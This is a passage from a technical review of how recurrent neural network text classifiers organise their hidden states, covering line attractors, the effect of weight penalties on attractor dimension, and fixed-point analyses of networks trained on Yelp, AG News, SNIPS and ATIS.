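Aitken and colleagues also trained networks on star ratings with increasingly strong L2 regularisation, which penalises squared weights. The effects of word order disappeared first, then the plane shrank to a line, and finally to a point. Once the plane has shrunk to a point, every review leads to the same final state, so the scores come entirely from the constants and the network can do no better than guess from how common each rating is.

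It makes sense that word order is lost first, since the GRU gained so little from it on two-label Yelp reviews. A penalty on weights should remove such a small benefit before affecting the main totals.

The step from plane to line to point has a close parallel in a simple model. Replace the network with two matrices $A$ and $B$ whose product has to match the centred count table $M$, and penalise the squared size of both:

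$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|AB - M\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2\right)$$

The best solution keeps the patterns in $M$ but reduces each singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma - \lambda$, or to zero if $\lambda$ is larger than $\sigma$. For the invented ratings table, the singular values are 16.1 and 10.6. If $\lambda$ is below 10.6, both patterns remain and the solution is a plane. If $\lambda$ is between 10.6 and 16.1, only the sentiment pattern remains, and above 16.1 the solution is zero.

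In a recurrent network, holding a total has a cost of its own. For any square matrix $W$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_a$,

$$\sum_a |\lambda_a|^2 \le \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2$$

A vanilla network needs an eigenvalue near 1 for every total it holds, so $d$ totals require recurrent weights whose squares add up to at least about $d$. The tanh activation can't lower this minimum, because its slope is never greater than 1. Each total adds about 1 to the minimum, whether it decides every label or matters in only a few reviews. As the penalty on squared weights grows, the network should therefore drop the less useful totals first. Gated networks can also hold values by copying them, so their minimum is different.

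### Why the AG News tetrahedron becomes a square

In networks trained on the four AG News categories, stronger regularisation also flattened the tetrahedron into a square, which reduces the number of totals from three to two.

In models with several layers, weight penalties tend to favour fewer dimensions than the simplex has, which offers a partial explanation. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) proved this for squared error in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* and found such solutions in networks trained on real data. Garrod and Keating extended the result to the loss that classifiers normally use, and proved that the number of non-negligible singular values in the best solutions stays below a fixed bound as layers are added.

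A calculation without nonlinearities shows why depth matters. Suppose that $L$ weight matrices multiply to give a table of class scores with singular values $\sigma_a$. The smallest possible sum of their squared weights is

$$L\sum_a \sigma_a^{2/L}$$

If the correct class must outscore each of its three rivals by at least 1, a tetrahedron has three singular values of 1 and a square has two singular values of 2. With two weight matrices, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 6 for the tetrahedron and 8 for the square. With four, it is 12 for the tetrahedron and 11.3 for the square. Adding layers increases the penalty for using another dimension relative to the penalty for strengthening the signal in an existing one. The parallel with recurrent networks is loose because they reuse the same weights at every word.

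None of this determines which class goes to which corner. There are three ways to place four classes on a square, depending on which class sits opposite sports. Evidence for a class counts fully against the class at the opposite corner and doesn't affect the two neighbours, so the best candidates for opposite corners are classes whose word counts are strongly negatively correlated. Sports and business have a correlation of −0.81. If all four classes were equally distinct, every pair would have a correlation of −1/3 after subtracting each word's average.

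Aitken and colleagues found that the order of the corners followed the correlations between the classes, and 26 of 30 training runs produced the same order. If each run had ended in one of the three arrangements at random, the chance of at least 26 matching would be less than one in 100 million. This is some of the clearest evidence that word statistics shape the geometry. The categories are interchangeable in the theory of weight penalties, so that theory doesn't predict any particular order.

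### How far the data determine the geometry

The attractor's dimension depends on the penalty used in training as well as on the dataset. When Aitken and colleagues varied the penalty, the attractor went from a plane to a line to a point, although the reviews and labels stayed the same. Their conclusion that the structure of the training dataset determines the attractor's dimension and geometry is therefore too strong. This change cannot be predicted from a table of word counts unless the calculation includes the penalty.

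The loss function matters as well. *Neural Collapse in Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression* (2025) analyses a loss designed for ordered labels. Instead of giving each rating its own score, the model computes a single score $z$ and compares it with a series of thresholds $\theta_k$:

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = g(\theta_k - z)$$

where $g$ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. In the best solution, the average final states for the ratings fall on one line in their natural order, and if the penalty is strong enough, they all collapse to zero. The analysis treats final states as free variables, so it doesn't prove that a recurrent network trained on Yelp in this way would have a line attractor. But the only training signal that reaches the final state would point along a single readout vector, which gives a second total no direct support. The word counts for "okay"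 and "horrible" would be just as they were when the network formed a plane.

The choice of which weights to penalise can also alter the number of dimensions, and a stronger penalty can add a dimension as well as remove one. In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) studied a simplified model with squared error, in which the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With a weak penalty on the constants in the scores, the average features of balanced classes form a simplex. As the penalty increases, they become perpendicular. For three classes, the angles between them shrink from 120° to 90° and the number of dimensions grows from two to three. This happens because the constants can supply the part of the target that all classes share, but when the penalty on them is strong, the features have to supply it.

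Architecture also influences the dimension. Update-gate networks tend to form squares. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that the dimension of its networks' state space is related to the number of units and the size of the word vectors.

The data still strongly affect the geometry. With the same type of network and the same loss, ordered ratings gave a plane where unordered classes gave a simplex, and the correlations between news categories predicted how the corners of the square would line up. Word counts are best understood as ranking the totals that a network could usefully keep. How many of the top-ranked totals it does keep depends on the loss, the penalty and the architecture. The cleanest way to measure their separate effects would be to train on one set of reviews and vary one of these choices at a time. A cumulative-link loss on five-star Yelp reviews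 would be a good first test, since the theory suggests it would give a line where the usual loss gives a plane.

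## Exceptions: other architectures and short queries to assistants

Maheswaranathan and colleagues described counting along a line attractor as a nearly universal mechanism. They trained four architectures on three sentiment datasets and analysed the best network from each of the twelve combinations. Aitken and colleagues then found the same qualitative features in LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate networks trained on other kinds of label, but they left out the vanilla network. The two studies share authors and methods, so tests by other groups are especially important. The most direct of these tests used queries to voice assistants, and its results only partly fit the account. The original studies also contain exceptions.

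### Exceptions among review and news classifiers

The vanilla network trained on Yelp has an unstable oscillation, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues mention as another solution to the task. An oscillation is unstable when a pair of complex eigenvalues has a magnitude above 1. The state then spirals away from the fixed point until the limits of the tanh function stop it. With a magnitude of 1.01, a spiral would grow almost sixfold over 175 words. The network could still count if the spiral lay in directions that don't affect the readout, but the line attractor hypothesis predicts that all the fixed points attract nearby states, and in this network some would not.

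The vanilla network also handles modifiers differently. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that shuffling the words of a review made no difference to it, and that "not" hardly changed its score for "awesome" or "awful". They suspect this is because vanilla networks are hard to train, since in theory the architecture could process modifiers as a GRU does. There is therefore evidence of counting in all four architectures, but of a modifier subspace only in the gated ones.

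On four-class AG News, the update-gate network seemed to always form a square, while GRUs and LSTMs formed a tetrahedron under ordinary regularisation. Aitken and colleagues attributed the square to correlations between the news categories, but these correlations can't explain why only one architecture formed a two-dimensional shape instead of a three-dimensional one, since all three trained on the same articles.

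In the most heavily regularised networks, the weight penalty shrank the plane for star ratings to a point and no mode lasted nearly as long as a review, yet the networks still scored above chance. Aitken and colleagues could not explain how. The networks may have relied on the last few words of each review. A network with a single fixed point still moves away from it at every informative word, and a mode with a time constant of five words keeps 37% of that push after five more words, so the final state would depend on how the review ends. A network can evidently classify text to some extent without adding up evidence over the whole text, and it may not need a slow mode at all when the text has only a few words.

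### Comparing networks by imitation

Fixed points describe one network at a time. Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, compared whole collections of networks by training a single GRU to imitate all of them. The imitator receives an extra input, a short vector $\theta_n$ that it learns separately for each original network $n$. Training minimises

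$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|V_n(\tilde h_t) - h_t\|^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t d(\tilde y_t, y_t)$$

where $h_t$ and $y_t$ are the original's hidden state and output, the symbols with tildes are the imitator's, $V_n$ is a learned map between the two state spaces, and $d$ measures the difference between outputs. Networks with similar dynamics should end up with similar values of $\theta$.

The values for GRUs and vanilla networks trained on IMDB formed separate groups, as did those for GRUs trained on IMDB and on AG News. The two architectures can therefore be told apart even when the task is the same. But separate groups needn't mean separate mechanisms, because GRUs trained on all, half or a quarter of the available IMDB reviews also formed separate groups. Among the sentiment networks, the imitator's fixed points formed line attractors that changed smoothly with $\theta$. Averaging the $\theta$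 of two networks also gave a working classifier with similar accuracy. Both results suggest that the networks use variants of one mechanism. However, they are only indirect evidence about vanilla networks, because the fixed points are those of the imitator, which is a GRU.

### Seven intents in four or five dimensions

Intent detection means labelling a request by what the person wants, such as a weather forecast or a song. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) analysed networks trained on SNIPS, a set of 14,484 queries to English voice assistants. The queries cover seven intents, all about equally common. The paper's example queries are five to seven words long, such as "Play twenties on Groove Shark". The same researchers extended the work in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection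 Problem* (2026).

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained vanilla networks, GRUs and LSTMs, mostly with 10 to 20 units, and used neither a weight penalty nor dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Under the simplex rule, a network trained on seven classes should use six dimensions. With 20 units, the GRU and the vanilla network needed four principal components to reach 95% of the variance, and the LSTM needed five. For every word-vector length they tried, they found a network that used fewer than six dimensions without losing accuracy.

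The final states fit the simplex account better, forming seven compact clusters, one for each intent. In a GRU with 16 units, the cluster centres were on average 4.75 from the initial state (standard deviation 0.56), and final states were on average 0.75 from the centre of their cluster. Each readout vector was closely aligned with one cluster (average cosine 0.95).

The fixed points did not fill a simplex. Starting from more than 25,000 visited states, the search found only a few stable points, along with saddles:

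| Network | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A saddle with one unstable direction sits on the boundary between regions that lead to different stable points. In the 10-unit GRU, such saddles lie between the stable points.

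These three stable points can't account for the labels by themselves. If the search missed no attractors and the 16-unit GRU kept running without input, almost every state would end up at one of them. The readout could then produce at most three labels, but the network distinguishes seven intents. The readout must therefore take the label from states that are still moving, or that have stalled somewhere other than a stable point.

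The counts may also be slightly off. A continuous update that keeps the state inside a bounded box has an odd number of fixed points if none of them has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The list has 12 for the 10-unit GRU, so the search probably missed one or included a slow point that isn't fixed.

### Why these networks use fewer dimensions

The SNIPS networks differ from those of Aitken and colleagues in several ways, so it is hard to isolate a cause. The 95% variance threshold is unlikely to be the main cause. A regular simplex with seven corners spreads its variance equally over six dimensions. Four of these would hold only 67% of the variance and five 83%, so the threshold would have counted all six. The threshold could still hide minor dimensions that affect a few labels.

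The lack of a weight penalty should have had the opposite effect, since Aitken and colleagues found that weaker penalties increase the number of dimensions. But early stopping might have acted like a penalty. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues stopped training soon after validation accuracy levelled off, so if networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, theirs may not have had time to learn the weaker ones.

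The number of dimensions varied with the size of the hidden layer, so small hidden layers are a possible cause, although even a layer of 10 units can represent six dimensions.

A better explanation is that a short query seldom contains evidence for several classes, so keeping six separate totals seldom helps. If every query contained evidence for only one intent, two dimensions would be enough, because seven readout vectors of equal length could be spaced evenly around a circle, about 51° apart. A state pointing along one of them would score 1 for that intent and 0.62 for each of its two neighbours. Shared vocabulary could also reduce the number of dimensions, since two of the intents concern music. The word-count method of Aitken and colleagues could predict the dimension from the queries alone, but the SNIPS studies don't report such a prediction.

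Networks trained on short texts can still have slow points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found line attractors in networks trained on single sentences from film reviews, and Aitken and colleagues found two slow modes in networks trained on Reddit comments that average 16 words. The most useful experiment would swap the settings by training a 16-unit GRU without a penalty on AG News and a 256-unit GRU with a penalty on SNIPS.

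### Slow surfaces and isolated attractors

Part of the difference in fixed points may come from the definition of "slow". The SNIPS search accepted a point if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|h - F(h,0)\|^2 < 10^{-8}$$

which limits the state's movement to 0.00014 per step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the same number but divided the squared movement by the number of units. For 256 units, that allows a movement of 0.0016, about 11 times as far.

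Yet a short query calls for a looser limit than a long review. A state that moves 0.01 per word travels 0.07 in seven words, about a tenth of the typical distance between a final state and its cluster centre in the 16-unit GRU. Such a state is effectively motionless for labelling a query, but its speed is 70 times the SNIPS search's limit, so the search could have rejected a whole surface of these states.

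The studies also kept different kinds of points. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues kept critical points of the speed function, where no nearby point is slower. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo sought every slow point, whether or not it was a local minimum. On a slow surface where speed varies slightly, the first approach finds a few isolated points and the second finds points all over the surface.

Speed varies across the AG News triangle and is lowest near the corners. On the speed map that Aitken and colleagues made for a GRU trained on three categories, the state moves less than about 0.003 per word everywhere in the triangle, so it drifts by at most about 0.1 during an average article. They said their experiments could not determine whether any of these points are exact fixed points. With a strict enough speed threshold, only the regions near the corners might count as approximate fixed points.

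The filled triangle and the isolated SNIPS points could therefore be the same kind of structure at different time scales, though none of these studies tested this. If the triangle's corners attract the state very weakly, the triangle acts as a continuous surface during an article, but over thousands of steps it has three stable points at its corners, three saddles on its edges and one point with two unstable directions in the middle. The 16-unit GRU has the same number of each. The match may be a coincidence, since that network classifies seven intents. A simplex with seven corners would have seven stable points and 21 saddles on its edges, far more than the search found in any of the networks.

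Theory makes the idea plausible. When Ságodi and colleagues randomly perturbed the weights of a six-unit network with a ring attractor, the ring broke up into between 2 and 12 fixed points. The number depended on the direction of the perturbation, not its size, so a count of stable points is a poor measure of how close a network is to a continuous attractor. The speed of drift is a better measure, because if drift along an attracting slow surface never exceeds $\eta$, and attraction from the sides is clearly faster, then a change of at most $\eta$ to the rule of motion is enough to make the surface a true continuous attractor.

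Network size may also matter. Ságodi and colleagues describe a standard model that stores an angle as a bump of activity on a ring of $N$ units and has $N$ stable points. If text classifiers behave similarly, a network with 16 units would have fewer and more widely spaced stable points than one with 256.

Researchers could settle the question for SNIPS by taking the final states of the test queries, continuing to run the network with zero input, and recording how long the seven clusters take to merge. If merging takes hundreds of steps, the queries end on a slow surface and the stable points hardly matter, but if it takes only five or ten, the attractors are strong enough to shape the computation during a query. The same test on AG News, run for thousands of steps, would show whether states in the triangle eventually drift to its corners.

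A speed map of the whole surface would add more detail than another search for slow points. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, note that numerical searches alone can't fully distinguish slow points from fixed points. They got around this by training networks whose recurrent weights form a single pattern, $m n^\top/N$. One number $\kappa$ then describes the memory, and without input it follows

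$$\tau\dot\kappa = -\kappa + \frac{1}{N}\,n^\top \tanh(m\kappa + b)$$

where $b$ is a vector of constants. The formula gives the exact speed at every position. Networks that had to remember two numbers and output their sum formed an approximate line attractor for $\kappa$ between 0 and 2, where the speed was almost zero but not exactly zero. Ordinary text classifiers have no such formula, but researchers can still calculate the speed at many points on a grid, as Aitken and colleagues did.

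### Searching with zero input

All the searches for fixed points in text classifiers described here set the input to zero. This suits Yelp reviews, where stretches of neutral words barely change the network's state and the average word vector gave the same results as zero. It may suit a seven-word query less well, because most of the words could carry information and the network produces its label right after the last word. The SNIPS studies don't report a check with the average word vector.

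Even a small input can change which fixed points exist. Take a single unit that follows

$$h_t = \tanh(1.2\,h_{t-1} + x)$$

With $x = 0$, it has stable points at about 0.66 and −0.66. A constant input of 0.06 is enough to eliminate the negative one. Similarly, some of the stable points in the SNIPS networks may disappear while the networks process actual words, and others may exist only for particular words. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues carried out only the first of the three steps they describe, the search for fixed points. The other two are to linearise the network around those points and then to add changing inputs. Repeating the search with the vectors of common words as input would show which points survive.

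### Rare intents on ATIS

The 2026 study also used ATIS, a set of 5,871 real customer queries about air travel. The queries are labelled with 26 intents, but 74% of them have the intent "flight". The researchers trained a GRU with 64 units and dropout, and analysed the 16 intents that occur in both the training and the test data. Nine dimensions held 95% of the variance, compared with the 15 that the simplex rule predicts for 16 classes. As with the rare emotions in GoEmotions, rare intents add so little variance that this measure can miss them. The study doesn't report a search for fixed points in this network.

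Overall accuracy was 93.7%, but always answering "flight" would score 71% on the same test queries. The F1 score shows performance on each intent more clearly. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of queries given a label that actually have that intent) with recall (the share of queries with that intent that are given the label). F1 was 0.97 for "flight" and 0 for "meal", and the unweighted average over the 16 intents was 0.69.

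To explain the failures, the researchers separated two things that a network has to get right. It has to bring queries with the same intent to a region of their own, and the readout vector for that intent has to point at the region. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 if states are much nearer to their own cluster than to any other and negative if they are nearer to another one. They measured alignment as the cosine between the readout vector and the centre of the cluster. Combining the two gave four patterns:

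| Pattern | Example | F1 | Separation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | Flight | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Both fail | Meal | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |
| Separate but misaligned | Flight number | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Aligned but not separate | Aircraft | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |

The last pattern is possible because a label depends only on which readout vector gives the highest score. States for one intent can be scattered among those for another and still score highest for their own intent.

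The distinction is useful, but the evidence for some of the patterns is thin. The only clear example of misalignment, "flight number", has eight test queries. "Flight time" counts as a success without separation based on one query. "Quantity" fits none of the patterns. It has good separation (0.77) and alignment (0.88), and the network found all three of its test queries, but its F1 score is only 0.55 because the network also gave the label to about five other queries. A cosine also doesn't reflect the length of a readout vector or the constant added to its score, both of which imbalanced training could affect.

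Rarity alone also does not determine which intents fail. "Capacity" had only 16 training queries and "airport" 20, yet their F1 scores were 0.86 and 0.85. "Distance" also had 20 but scored 0.33. This is probably because some rare intents have distinctive words while others share theirs with "flight". A table of word counts by intent could test this explanation.
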